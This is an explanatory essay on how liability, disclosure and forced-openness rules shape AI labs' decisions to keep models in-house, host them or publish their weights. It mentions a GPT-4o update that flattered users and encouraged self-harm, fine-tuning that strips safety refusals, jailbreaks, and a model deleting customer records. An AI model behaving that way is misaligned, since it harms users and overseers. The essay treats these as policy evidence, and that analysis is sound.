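# How liability and disclosure rules change AI labs' decisions to release models

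## Ways of releasing a model and the rules that can attach to them

AI labs train large AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that store what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A lab with a finished model therefore has to decide who may use it and whether to give anyone outside the lab the weights. The law affects that decision through damages, fines, reporting duties and, occasionally, orders to give others access to a model.

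Suppose a lab's new model is very good at writing software, and therefore also at finding the flaws that attackers exploit. The lab's own engineers want to use it immediately. Customers would pay for it, security teams could use it to fix their systems, and criminals could use it to break into them. The lab can keep the model in-house, give a few vetted firms access, sell access over the internet, or put the weights online for anyone to download.

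### From in-house use to open weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from models closed to all outsiders to models published with their training data and code and no limits on use. For the law, the most important difference between these levels is how much control the developer keeps once the model is in use.

The most closed option is internal-only use. The lab can retrain the model or switch it off whenever it likes, and outsiders cannot test it and often cannot find out that it exists. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe labs running "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and note that in-house models can get powers no customer has, such as launching new training runs. Because an in-house model does not generate the complaints, outside research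 and press reports that a model on sale does, a regulator knows only what the lab reports about it.

With staged access, a lab releases a model to selected users first, and to others later or never. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, describes two variants. A lab may give the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public, or it may widen access in steps, so that problems show up at one stage before the next begins. The lab can monitor testers and cut off their access unless they have their own copy of the weights, but everyone else has to rely on the testers to look carefully for problems.

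Hosted access lets anyone who signs up use the model through an app, or through their own programs via an application programming interface (API), while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer can monitor this traffic, cap it and block users. The developer can also quickly change the model for all users. This allows it to repair a dangerous flaw quickly, but customers who relied on the old behaviour may lose it without notice. Outsiders can test a hosted model by sending it requests, and can sometimes bypass its safeguards with carefully worded ones ("jailbreaks"), but they cannot examine the weights, as some safety research requires.

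An open-weight release lets anyone run the model on their own machines, keep sensitive data there, study the model's inner workings, adapt it to a language no lab would choose to support, and pass on the result. Most such models are not "open source" in the software sense, because the developer withholds the training data and code. Running the largest ones is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally cost $200,000 or more, though users can rent computing power instead. Because of this expense, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the most capable open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights, co-wrote that framework.

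The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a better version, attach a licence, and ask websites to take copies down, but a determined user can ignore all of these measures. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. Much of the remaining control passes to other firms. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, includes among these the companies that adapt models, the sites that host them and the makers of applications. For example, a hosting site can remove a model built to produce fake nude pictures of real people, while the original developer may never learn that the model exists. This matters for liability because the party with the most money is often not the one that could have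 prevented the harm.

Engineers have looked for options between hosting a model and publishing its weights, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers, tying it to particular hardware, or publishing it in encrypted form. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds none of these ready for large models, so for now a lab that wants its model widely used must either host it or publish the weights. Practical encryption schemes, for example, work for models with tens of millions of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), but Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion.

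### Fine-tuning, and why publication is final

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. The person doing it collects requests and the answers they would like, then repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to bring its answers closer to those. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. A clinic can use it to teach a model how its doctors write notes. Labs use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but if the weights are open, someone who has them can adjust them again to undo the refusals.

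Users who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards with little effort. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid protections designed to resist it. Casper and colleagues report that, in outside tests, the best such protections have withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The two figures are compatible because training can reuse the same examples many times. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. Some models built this way have withstood thousands of steps, but even an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. And a model that never learned about biological weapons can still answer questions about them if the user supplies a textbook. External filters that screen a model's answers don't stop users who have the weights, because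 they can choose not to run the filters.

Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users did this while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

A company can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and the company restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights and more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Hugging Face could delete its own copy, which would stop casual users, but others would keep circulating. The French company Mistral once distributed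 a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A developer can also publish a correction to an open model, but it works only where users choose to install it.

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. A lab that is unsure how dangerous its model is, or how a court would treat any damage it causes, therefore gains something by waiting. A penalty imposed after publication can compensate victims and deter other developers, but it cannot take the model out of circulation. Keeping weights closed also depends on the lab's ability to prevent theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

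### Liability, disclosure and forced openness

Liability means having to pay for harm, and its usual basis is negligence. A person or company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and must pay if its failure to take that care injures someone. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, notes that AI developers already have this duty, and that it covers how they develop and store a model as well as how they release it. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the best main basis for claims over AI harms, partly because it takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

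Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, even if they were careful. The law reserves this rule for activities that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully. Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same class.

Product liability covers injuries from defective products. It also covers harms from misrepresentations about them, according to Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*. A claimant can usually argue breach of warranty, negligence or strict liability. Courts developed strict liability in the mid-twentieth century because, according to Lawfare, mass production meant buyers could no longer see how products were made. It is harder to say whether a model counts as a product. A new European Union directive counts software as one, even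 when users access it over a network. Ramakrishnan treats open-source release, private access and internal use as cases at the limits of what American product liability covers.

Fines differ from all of these because the money goes to the state and no one has to have been harmed. A legislature can also promise to protect firms from liability if they meet set conditions, which is called a safe harbour. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes this in its *AI Liability Report* (2025) as the "carrot" to liability's "stick", with the developer accepting audits and publishing information in exchange for protection from some lawsuits.

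A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to report facts about a model, its tests, its training data or incidents involving it, either to the public or only to a regulator. It does not require the lab to hand over the model itself.

A forced-openness remedy goes further by making a firm publish or license something it would have kept closed, either under an order or under a bargain struck to avoid one. An order to license a model to named competitors resembles staged access, and a court could later revoke it. But if a firm is ordered to publish weights and a higher court later overturns the order, the weights remain public.

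Each rule needs an event to set it off, and the events differ.

| Rule | Training | Internal use | Release | Harm | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Not alone | Not alone | Not alone | Yes, if carelessness at any stage caused it | Not alone |
| Strict liability | Not alone | Not alone | Not alone | Yes, however careful the lab was | Not alone |
| Product liability | No | Doubtful | Usually needed, together with harm | Yes, if a defect caused it | If a false claim about the product led to injury |
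| Fines | If a statute says so | If a statute says so | If a statute says so | If a statute says so | Common penalty for breaking a disclosure duty |
| Disclosure mandate | Yes, e.g. registration | Yes, e.g. risk summaries | Yes, e.g. a public report | Yes, e.g. an incident report | Breaks the duty |
| Forced-openness remedy | Not alone | Not alone | Not alone | Possible, e.g. harm to competitors | Possible |

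The column for internal use deserves the most attention. A lab can avoid a rule that applies only on release by keeping the model in-house, and can still use it there as much as it likes. Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules enacted or proposed by the end of 2025 and found some form of this gap in all of them. The California and New York statutes both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a lab does not have to publish the required report until then. For in-house use, the statutes require confidential quarterly summaries, and a safety review before a lab uses a model "extensively", a word neither statute defines. A federal bill would bar noncompliant labs from deploying models, but it counts a model as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody.

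European law is less clear. The EU's AI Act distinguishes "placing on the market" from "putting into service", and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reads the second phrase as referring to internal use. Kwon and Casper lean the same way. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and calls the question open.

Negligence has no such gap in principle, but in practice someone has to be harmed first and then trace the harm to a model they may never have heard of.

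There are four positions on these rules. Defenders of open release say developers who publish weights should not be liable for what others later do with them, since the threat of lawsuits would end a practice that benefits research and competition. Advocates of developer liability say a lab that does not pay for the harm its models cause will release too much, too early and with too little care. Supporters of disclosure want labs to report what they know about their models before anyone decides what else to require. Advocates of forced openness think the greater danger is a few firms keeping powerful models to themselves, and want courts or regulators to make those firms open some of them.

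These camps weigh freedom, safety and corporate power differently, but they also disagree about facts. They dispute whether the prospect of paying damages changes which models a lab releases and how, or only its insurance and terms of service. They also dispute whether labs that must report what they find respond by testing less or writing vaguer reports. It is also unclear how many would-be users, including malicious ones, turn to another model when a lab withholds its own. Finally, the camps disagree about whether open weights help attackers more than they help the people who find and fix flaws.

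## How expected liability enters a lab's release decision

The prospect of paying damages gives a lab a reason to release a model in a safer way, but the reason can be too weak to change what the lab does. Economists who study accident law treat damages as one more business cost. For each release mode, the lab starts with the private value, meaning everything the lab itself gains, such as sales or a larger market share. It subtracts what it spends on safeguards, and then the damages it expects to pay:

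payoff = private value − safeguard cost − *s* × expected harm

Expected harm is the chance of an accident or misuse multiplied by the damage it would do to third parties. The share of that harm the lab will have to pay for is *s*, which ranges from 0 to 1. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish two reasons why *s* falls below 1: some defendants cannot pay, and others never get caught. The second problem is likely to be worse with open weights, because the victim of a hack may never learn which model the attacker used.

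### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical lab has one finished model. Publishing the weights is worth $120 million to the lab, perhaps because it wants other companies to build on its model. Hosted access is worth $100 million and internal-only use $40 million. Expected harm is $80 million with open weights, $30 million with hosted access and $10 million with internal use. The lab can also spend $10 million on safeguards, which cut the expected harm from hosted access to $12 million, but from open weights only to $72 million, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards.

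| Lab's choice | Expected harm | Payoff at *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.25 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 80 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 72 | 110 | 92 | 74 | 38 |
| Hosted access | 30 | 100 | 92.5 | 85 | 70 |
| Hosted access with safeguards | 12 | 90 | 87 | 84 | 78 |
| Internal-only use | 10 | 40 | 37.5 | 35 | 30 |

If publishing a model's weights is worth 20 more to a lab than offering hosted access, the lab publishes them when it faces no liability, even if publishing causes 50 more in expected harm. If the lab must pay for a share *s* of the harm, publishing adds 50 × *s* to its expected liability. The two options are equally attractive when 50 × *s* = 20, or *s* = 0.40, and the lab chooses hosted access when *s* is higher.

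The lab does not buy safeguards yet. They cost 10 and reduce the harm from hosted access by 18, so they save the lab money only when 18 × *s* is more than 10, or *s* is above about 0.56. With open weights, they would reduce the harm by only 8, which is less than they cost, so the lab would not buy them even if it had to pay for all the harm.

Expected harm falls from 80 to 30 at the first of these points and from 30 to 12 at the second. A change in liability that crosses neither point changes how much the lab expects to pay in damages but doesn't prevent any harm. For example, if a new law raised *s* from 0.10 to 0.35, the lab would expect to pay another 20 in damages and would still publish the weights.

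Even under full liability for harm, this lab would not keep its model in-house, because safeguarded hosting would still be worth 78 and internal use only 30. But if the state also fined the lab 50 for giving any outsider access, whether or not harm resulted, safeguarded hosting would be worth 28 and the lab would keep the model in-house. A penalty for staying closed would instead favor open release, by lowering the payoff from hosting and internal use.

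### Benefits the lab does not capture

The private value of 120 leaves out what other people gain from open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues against publishing the weights of the most capable models, but it accepts that open weights allow independent audits and reproducible research, and make users less dependent on a few providers. The lab earns little or nothing from most of these benefits.

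At full liability, publishing the weights is worth 40 to the lab and safeguarded hosting is worth 78, so the lab chooses hosting. The comparison for society should also include the benefits to outsiders. Switching to hosting therefore improves welfare only if outsiders gain less than 38 more from open weights than from hosted access. If they gain 20 more, the switch leaves society 18 better off. If they gain 50 more, it leaves society 12 worse off, and liability has deterred a worthwhile release.

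Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI misuse is that a firm that pays all the costs of its activity but collects only some of the benefits will do too little of it. He thinks the gap between the total benefits and the firm's share is especially wide for general-purpose models because they have so many uses. He expects strict liability to affect how models behave as well as which ones labs release. Suppose a user asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it will train the model to refuse far more often than is good for users as a whole.

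The standard reply is that the state should subsidise the benefits and leave liability alone. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, defends this combination as the right response in principle. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the particular choices that liability distorts. In the worked example, a grant of 50 that the lab receives whatever it does raises every payoff equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. A grant of 50 for open weights alone would raise the payoff from publishing to 90 and lead the lab to publish, but the government would need to know that outsiders really gain that much. A court weighing the same benefits in a negligence case would also need a similar estimate.

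### Care and activity level

The difference between negligence and strict liability depends on the distinction between level of care and level of activity, which Shavell (1980) set out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* using the example of driving. A driver chooses both how carefully to drive (care) and how many miles to drive (activity). Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, so more miles mean more accidents.

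In his model, *x* is care, *y* is the amount of activity, *a*(*x*, *y*) is the driver's benefit after the cost of care, and *l*(*x*) is the expected accident loss per unit of activity. Social welfare is *a*(*x*, *y*) − *y* × *l*(*x*). Under strict liability the driver pays for every accident, so this is also the driver's own payoff, and the driver chooses both care and mileage correctly. Under negligence a driver who takes the required care pays nothing for accidents, so the driver's payoff is just *a*(*x*, *y*), and the driver will take a trip even if its expected harm to others exceeds its benefit.

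Courts could in theory consider whether a trip was worth making, but Shavell doubts they could determine this. He adds that the same problem affects anything else courts leave out of the standard of care. For example, if courts do not consider how much a firm spends on safety research, the firm will spend too little. His proof that strict liability gives the right result assumes that the benefits of the activity go to the injurer or its customers, so it does not resolve the objection about benefits to outsiders.

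Installing filters is plainly care, but publishing the weights could count as either care or activity, and the classification can decide the outcome. If a court asks only whether the lab took every safeguard worth its cost, given its release mode, a lab that publishes the weights without safeguards has been careful, because safeguards on open weights cost 10 and prevent only 8 of harm. The lab owes nothing and keeps the full 120. If the court also asks whether publishing was reasonable, it will find the lab careless unless outsiders gain at least 38 more from open weights than from hosting. If they gain less, a lab that can pay its debts will host the model with safeguards, owe nothing and keep 90.

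According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues for strict liability partly because he believes courts will not ask whether releasing a model was itself careless. Ramakrishnan thinks it more natural to call releasing a dangerous model careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The ruling only partly supports his view, because an open model usually has many harmless users, and a court would have to weigh their benefits against the harm other users do. Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their own competence or prefer to leave the policy to legislators.

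### Harm larger than the firm

A firm cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage and will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss. He shows that such people take too little care and also take up risky activities they should avoid. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it stands to lose only the $100 million.

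In the worked example, the expected harm of 80 from open weights might be a 1% chance of an $8 billion disaster. A lab with $2 billion would expect to pay 1% of $2 billion, or 20, which makes *s* equal to 0.25. It would publish the weights even if the law made it liable for all the harm. If hosting made the same disaster less likely, the lab would need more than $3.2 billion for liability to make hosted access the better choice. If hosting instead made the disaster smaller, say $3 billion at the same 1% chance, the lab would lose its $2 billion in either disaster, so liability would give it no reason to host. Ramakrishnan gives a larger example of the same situation, in which a developer chooses between a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a 1% risk of $5 trillion. He thinks the worst AI accidents could bankrupt even the richest developers. A large lab can pay in full for ordinary harms,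 such as one patient's injury.

Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, more care only makes a payment less likely, while under negligence, enough care removes the liability. If a court's standard of care covers the choice of release mode, and outsiders gain about the same from either mode, the hypothetical lab can earn a guaranteed 90 under negligence by hosting the model with safeguards. It will do so once *s* passes 0.375, whereas under strict liability it buys the safeguards only once *s* passes 0.56. This advantage disappears if courts treat publication as an activity they will not judge.

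Insurance might cover harm that exceeds a firm's assets, but firms that could not pay for that harm themselves have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the buyer would never have borne. The state can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can observe how careful a firm is and set its premium accordingly. If they cannot, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful, and compulsory insurance can leave the public less safe. The state can also require minimum assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may shut out some firms that ought to take part. For example, a small chemical plant might easily be able to pay for the $100,000 of harm it causes on average, yet not own the $2 million that its worst accident would cost.

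In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes compulsory insurance that covers only AI catastrophes, provided by a specialised insurer that the few largest developers would ideally jointly own. This insurer would have reason to inspect the labs closely. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but states that it did not fund the research.

### When users do the harm

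Much of the harm that worries AI regulators would come from people misusing a model. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied this problem with guns as their main example. If users can pay for the harm they do, the law should hold them liable and not the manufacturer. Users will then be careful and want safe products. If users cannot pay, and are all about equally dangerous, the best strict liability rule makes the user pay first and the manufacturer cover the rest. The manufacturer then has a reason to design a safer product, and the price rises to reflect the remaining harm.

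The result can reverse when some users are much more dangerous than others. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine percent of buyers are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01 and each do $300 of harm that they cannot pay for. If the manufacturer is not liable, it sells at $10 and everyone buys. If it is liable, the average harm adds $3 to the price. At $13 the harmless buyers stop buying, the price rises to $310, and only the dangerous buyers remain. For every 100 potential buyers, the net benefit to society falls from about $296 to one cent.

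The figures are deliberately extreme, and the result can reverse. If dangerous users are the first to stop buying as the price rises, manufacturer liability works better than leaving users to pay. The economic model also assumes that the manufacturer cannot tell its customers apart. A lab that hosts its AI model can do so to some extent, so it can aim restrictions at the users who cause harm. A lab that gives its weights away cannot target restrictions this way and has no price to raise, so its main response to liability is to stop publishing them, which affects harmless users as much as dangerous ones.

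Hay and Spier leave open how far responsibility should extend when several firms supply the products used to cause harm. The Oklahoma City bomber used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck, all from different companies. The same question arises when several firms handle an open model before an attacker uses it.

### Rivals, beliefs, courts and reputation

The worked example includes only one lab, but competitors would change both the private values and the harm. If a rival's service cut the value of hosted access from 100 to 70, the lab would keep publishing weights until *s* reached about 0.88. Trout considers the race for market share one of the main forces distorting labs' safety decisions.

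People who want to misuse a lab's model may also be able to use a rival's instead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's August 2025 tests of its open model gpt-oss-120b, in which open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as OpenAI's on questions relevant to biological weapons. If 60 of the 80 in expected harm would have happened anyway with another lab's model, publishing adds only 20, though a court might still hold the lab liable for all 80.

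The lab also has to estimate the harm. If it underestimates every risk by a factor of four, it will behave under full liability as if *s* were 0.25, and publish. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that differing beliefs also prevent a tax on expected harm from working, because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a model needs a limited trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. Withdrawal would work only if the weights had stayed private during the trial.

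Courts make mistakes, and even a careful lab may have to pay lawyers or settle a weak claim. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence liability can deter useful releases for this reason, and suggests that judges dismiss more weak cases early. Punitive damages, which courts add to punish outrageous conduct, can make a lab pay more than the harm it caused.

A lawsuit can also hurt a company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that firms fear this more than the damages themselves. If the invented lab expected to lose more than 20 in goodwill from publication, it would choose hosted access even if it faced no liability. A study of real releases could therefore easily attribute to liability law a decision that a lab made to protect its reputation. This is one reason to look at industries such as drugs, where liability rules changed and researchers could measure how firms responded.

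## The case against liability for released weights

Defenders of open release mostly accept that liability would discourage labs from publishing weights, and they think the public would be worse off. A lab that publishes weights cannot see what people do with the copies and cannot take them back. If the law makes the lab pay for harm that strangers do with altered copies, the lab can do very little to reduce that cost, so it stops publishing. Researchers then lose models whose internals they can study, smaller firms lose an alternative to a few large suppliers, and outsiders find it harder to check what labs say about their own products.

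In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that a law can apply equally to open and closed developers but burden the open ones much more. If developers were liable for all content generated with their models, including modified versions, those who release weights would face "severe liability risk", because users can alter an open model to produce illegal content. Companies with closed models control how customers use them, and by 2023 some had promised to cover their customers' copyright liabilities, which a lab could hardly do for everyone who downloads its weights.

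### Control after publication

Supporters and critics of open weights agree that publishers lose control of their models, but disagree about how the law should respond. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) points out that some rules would in practice ban open releases of the most capable models. It cites California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have given developers duties after release that a publisher of weights cannot carry out.

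Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that whoever controlled a choice should answer for the harm that follows from it. The developer would answer for training, testing and the decision to release. A company that builds a product on the model would answer for what the product can access and do, and users would answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert says Drupal already works this way. The project is not responsible for a fraudster's website that runs on its code, but it controls how it handles security flaws, so it keeps a reported flaw private until it has a fix and then tells site owners to upgrade.

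The rule works well for accidents. Suppose a company connects an open model to its customer database, and the model issues a command that deletes the records. The company was in a much better position to prevent the loss than the lab that published the weights, because it controlled the model's permissions and could have required a person to approve deletions.

Attacks are harder to fit into the scheme. A criminal who downloads a model, removes its refusals and connects it to hacking tools is the modifier, the product builder and the user at once. He is plainly responsible, but the police may never find him, and the lab may be the only other party that had any control over the model. The comparison with Drupal also fails, because site owners install security updates to keep their sites safe, while an attacker has no reason to install an update that makes his model refuse.

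Buytaert acknowledges this difficulty, writing that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release "could be the last ...". His rule therefore covers the choice to publish. It would protect a lab from claims over what users later did, but it would not protect a lab that published carelessly.

One of Buytaert's comparisons supports this reading. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm the customer later causes, although the bar had no control over the customer's car. A defender of open weights can answer that the bartender saw the customer while the lab never sees its users, but the lab doesn't see them because it chose to publish the weights. Choi goes further in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* and argues that liability should not depend on openness at all, since tort law does not excuse people who do harm while giving something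 away.

### Care before publication

The argument is weakest where it claims that care cannot reduce a publisher's liability. Most of the care that matters for an open model comes before release, when a lab can, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data or test what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that its model legislation on strict liability would give developers a "powerful incentive to make their models safe before release".

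Some defenders of open weights also think developers should help manage risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary that opposes most limits on publication, includes developers who "scrub their datasets" among those who should share this work. It also accepts that the law could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release.

How much liability would achieve depends on how well these measures work. In the worked example, safeguards on open weights were not worth their cost because users could remove them. Suppose instead that the lab could filter the training data for $10 million, cutting expected harm from $80 million to $30 million. Under full liability, the filtered open model would be worth 120 − 10 − 30 = 80 to the lab, slightly more than the 78 from hosting with safeguards. The lab would publish the weights at every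 level of liability, and liability would make the open model safer once the lab bore more than a fifth of the harm, because it would then pay for the filtering.

Filtering training data probably works better against some dangers than others. A lab can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good coding assistant. Hacking skills are harder to remove, because a model learns to find security flaws and to write sound software from much the same material.

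A better argument, from the AI Frontiers commentary, is that courts and agencies have little to guide them on what counts as reasonable care for an AI developer, and existing customs come mainly from closed labs. If reasonable care comes to mean monitoring users and blocking suspicious accounts, no developer that publishes weights can meet the standard, however well it filtered its data. Exempting cheaper models does not solve this, because the exemption ends just where open models start to compete with the best closed ones. A safe harbour that listed suitable precautions for open releases would remove much of this objection.

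According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Such a rule might not cover a criminal's deliberate use of an altered model. It is harder to say whether a copy that someone else has fine-tuned would still count as the open developer's model if it caused an accident. Developers also could not always pass the cost to whoever did the fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for instance, would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability.

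### Which labs would stop publishing

Reason, a libertarian magazine, predicted in 2024 that SB 1047 would lead developers to keep their models closed rather than risk liability for other people's changes. The bill was vetoed, so the prediction was never tested.

Liability would probably deter nonprofits more than companies that profit indirectly from open models. Some companies publish weights, or encourage others to, because it helps them sell other products. Shepard (2026), writing in Fortune, notes that open models could increase the use of AI worldwide and so raise sales of chips from firms such as Nvidia. Such companies can bear a good deal of expected liability. A nonprofit that gives a model away earns almost nothing from it, and the cost of defending one lawsuit could be enough to stop it from releasing models. Some of these smaller developers are also the most open. Bommasani and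 colleagues mention EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which tend to publish their training data as well as their weights. Liability could therefore prevent the releases that are most useful for research while commercial releases continue.

Publishing training data carries its own legal risk. Bommasani and colleagues cite lawsuits against Stability AI, which makes image generators, over its use of public datasets that allegedly included the plaintiffs' work. A developer that used the same data without disclosing it would be harder to sue. They suggest that requiring developers to disclose training data might help in some cases by removing the advantage of secrecy.

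American rules might also change where open models come from. Masnick (2026) warns in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that restrictions would guarantee that people build the wider open ecosystem on non-American tools. He was writing about bans, but liability could have a similar effect because a foreign lab with no American assets has little to fear from an American court.

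### What the public would lose

If liability discouraged releases, the public would lose access to the weights of future models but keep the copies already in circulation. Bommasani and colleagues list several kinds of research that need the weights, including studies of how models work internally and some security research. They also report that open developers scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than closed ones in a 2023 transparency index. That gap is limited evidence for open weights, because a developer willing to share its weights is probably more willing to share other information, and a disclosure law could obtain much of that information from closed labs.

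The evidence that releasing weights helps competition is also mixed. By August 2025, according to the AI Frontiers commentary, developers had shared more than 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show strong demand for models that people can alter, but they don't measure how many of the adapted versions are used. Nobel and colleagues caution that a company can publish weights and still charge for the cloud services or expertise that customers need, which makes customers dependent on it in another way.

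On 24 July 2026, much of the technology industry defended open weights in a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Four days earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reports emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral, and Tom's Hardware observed that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed over the following weekend, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026). Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, but Anthropic was not among them.

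The signatories concede that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

The letter does not mention liability, so a company could sign it and still believe that a careless publisher should pay damages. Damages also fit the signatories' description of a good protection, because a publisher pays them only after someone has been harmed. The signatures show that many businesses use or profit from open models, but they are weak evidence that those businesses oppose liability.

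Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days after the letter. Amodei opposes a ban and agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while organising a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and cites recent research on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. Both sides have money at stake, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

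A common objection to such tests is that attackers will remove the safeguards from a model that passed, so the model they use won't be the one that was tested. An article in Tech Policy Press discusses this objection and argues that government risk reviews should cover open models anyway. Testers can address much of the objection by removing the safeguards themselves before testing.

### Counting only the added harm

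Defenders of open weights also dispute how their critics count harm. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to depend on marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as search engines:

marginal risk = expected harm if the lab publishes − expected harm if it does not

If someone asks an open model how a dangerous virus spreads and Wikipedia gives the same answer, releasing the model adds no risk. The release does add risk if the model also helps them work out why their experiment failed and they could not have got that help elsewhere.

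In 2023 Bommasani and colleagues found little evidence that open models add to the risk from disinformation, biological weapons or phishing emails. Propagandists find it harder to spread false stories than to write them, and someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it. Bommasani and colleagues thought governments could often reduce these risks more by acting elsewhere, for example by having sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers. They made an exception for sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. Open image generators make these much easier to produce, and closed services are better at preventing them. Because such generators are fairly small, licensing rules for the largest models would miss them.

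The brief dates from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2, so its findings on biology and hacking are a poor guide to the models of 2026. The brief also warned that a lack of evidence did not mean there was no risk.

The test can reverse the result of the worked example. If $60 million of the $80 million in expected harm would happen anyway, a lab that pays only for the $20 million it adds gets $100 million from publishing. It therefore publishes, which is also better for society. A lab that had to pay for all $80 million would host the model instead.

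Marginal risk is a stronger argument against banning a release than against negligence liability. A regulator considering a ban has to estimate in advance how much harm the release would add. In a negligence case, the attack has happened and the victim normally has to show that the lab's carelessness caused the loss, so the lab can already argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its model.

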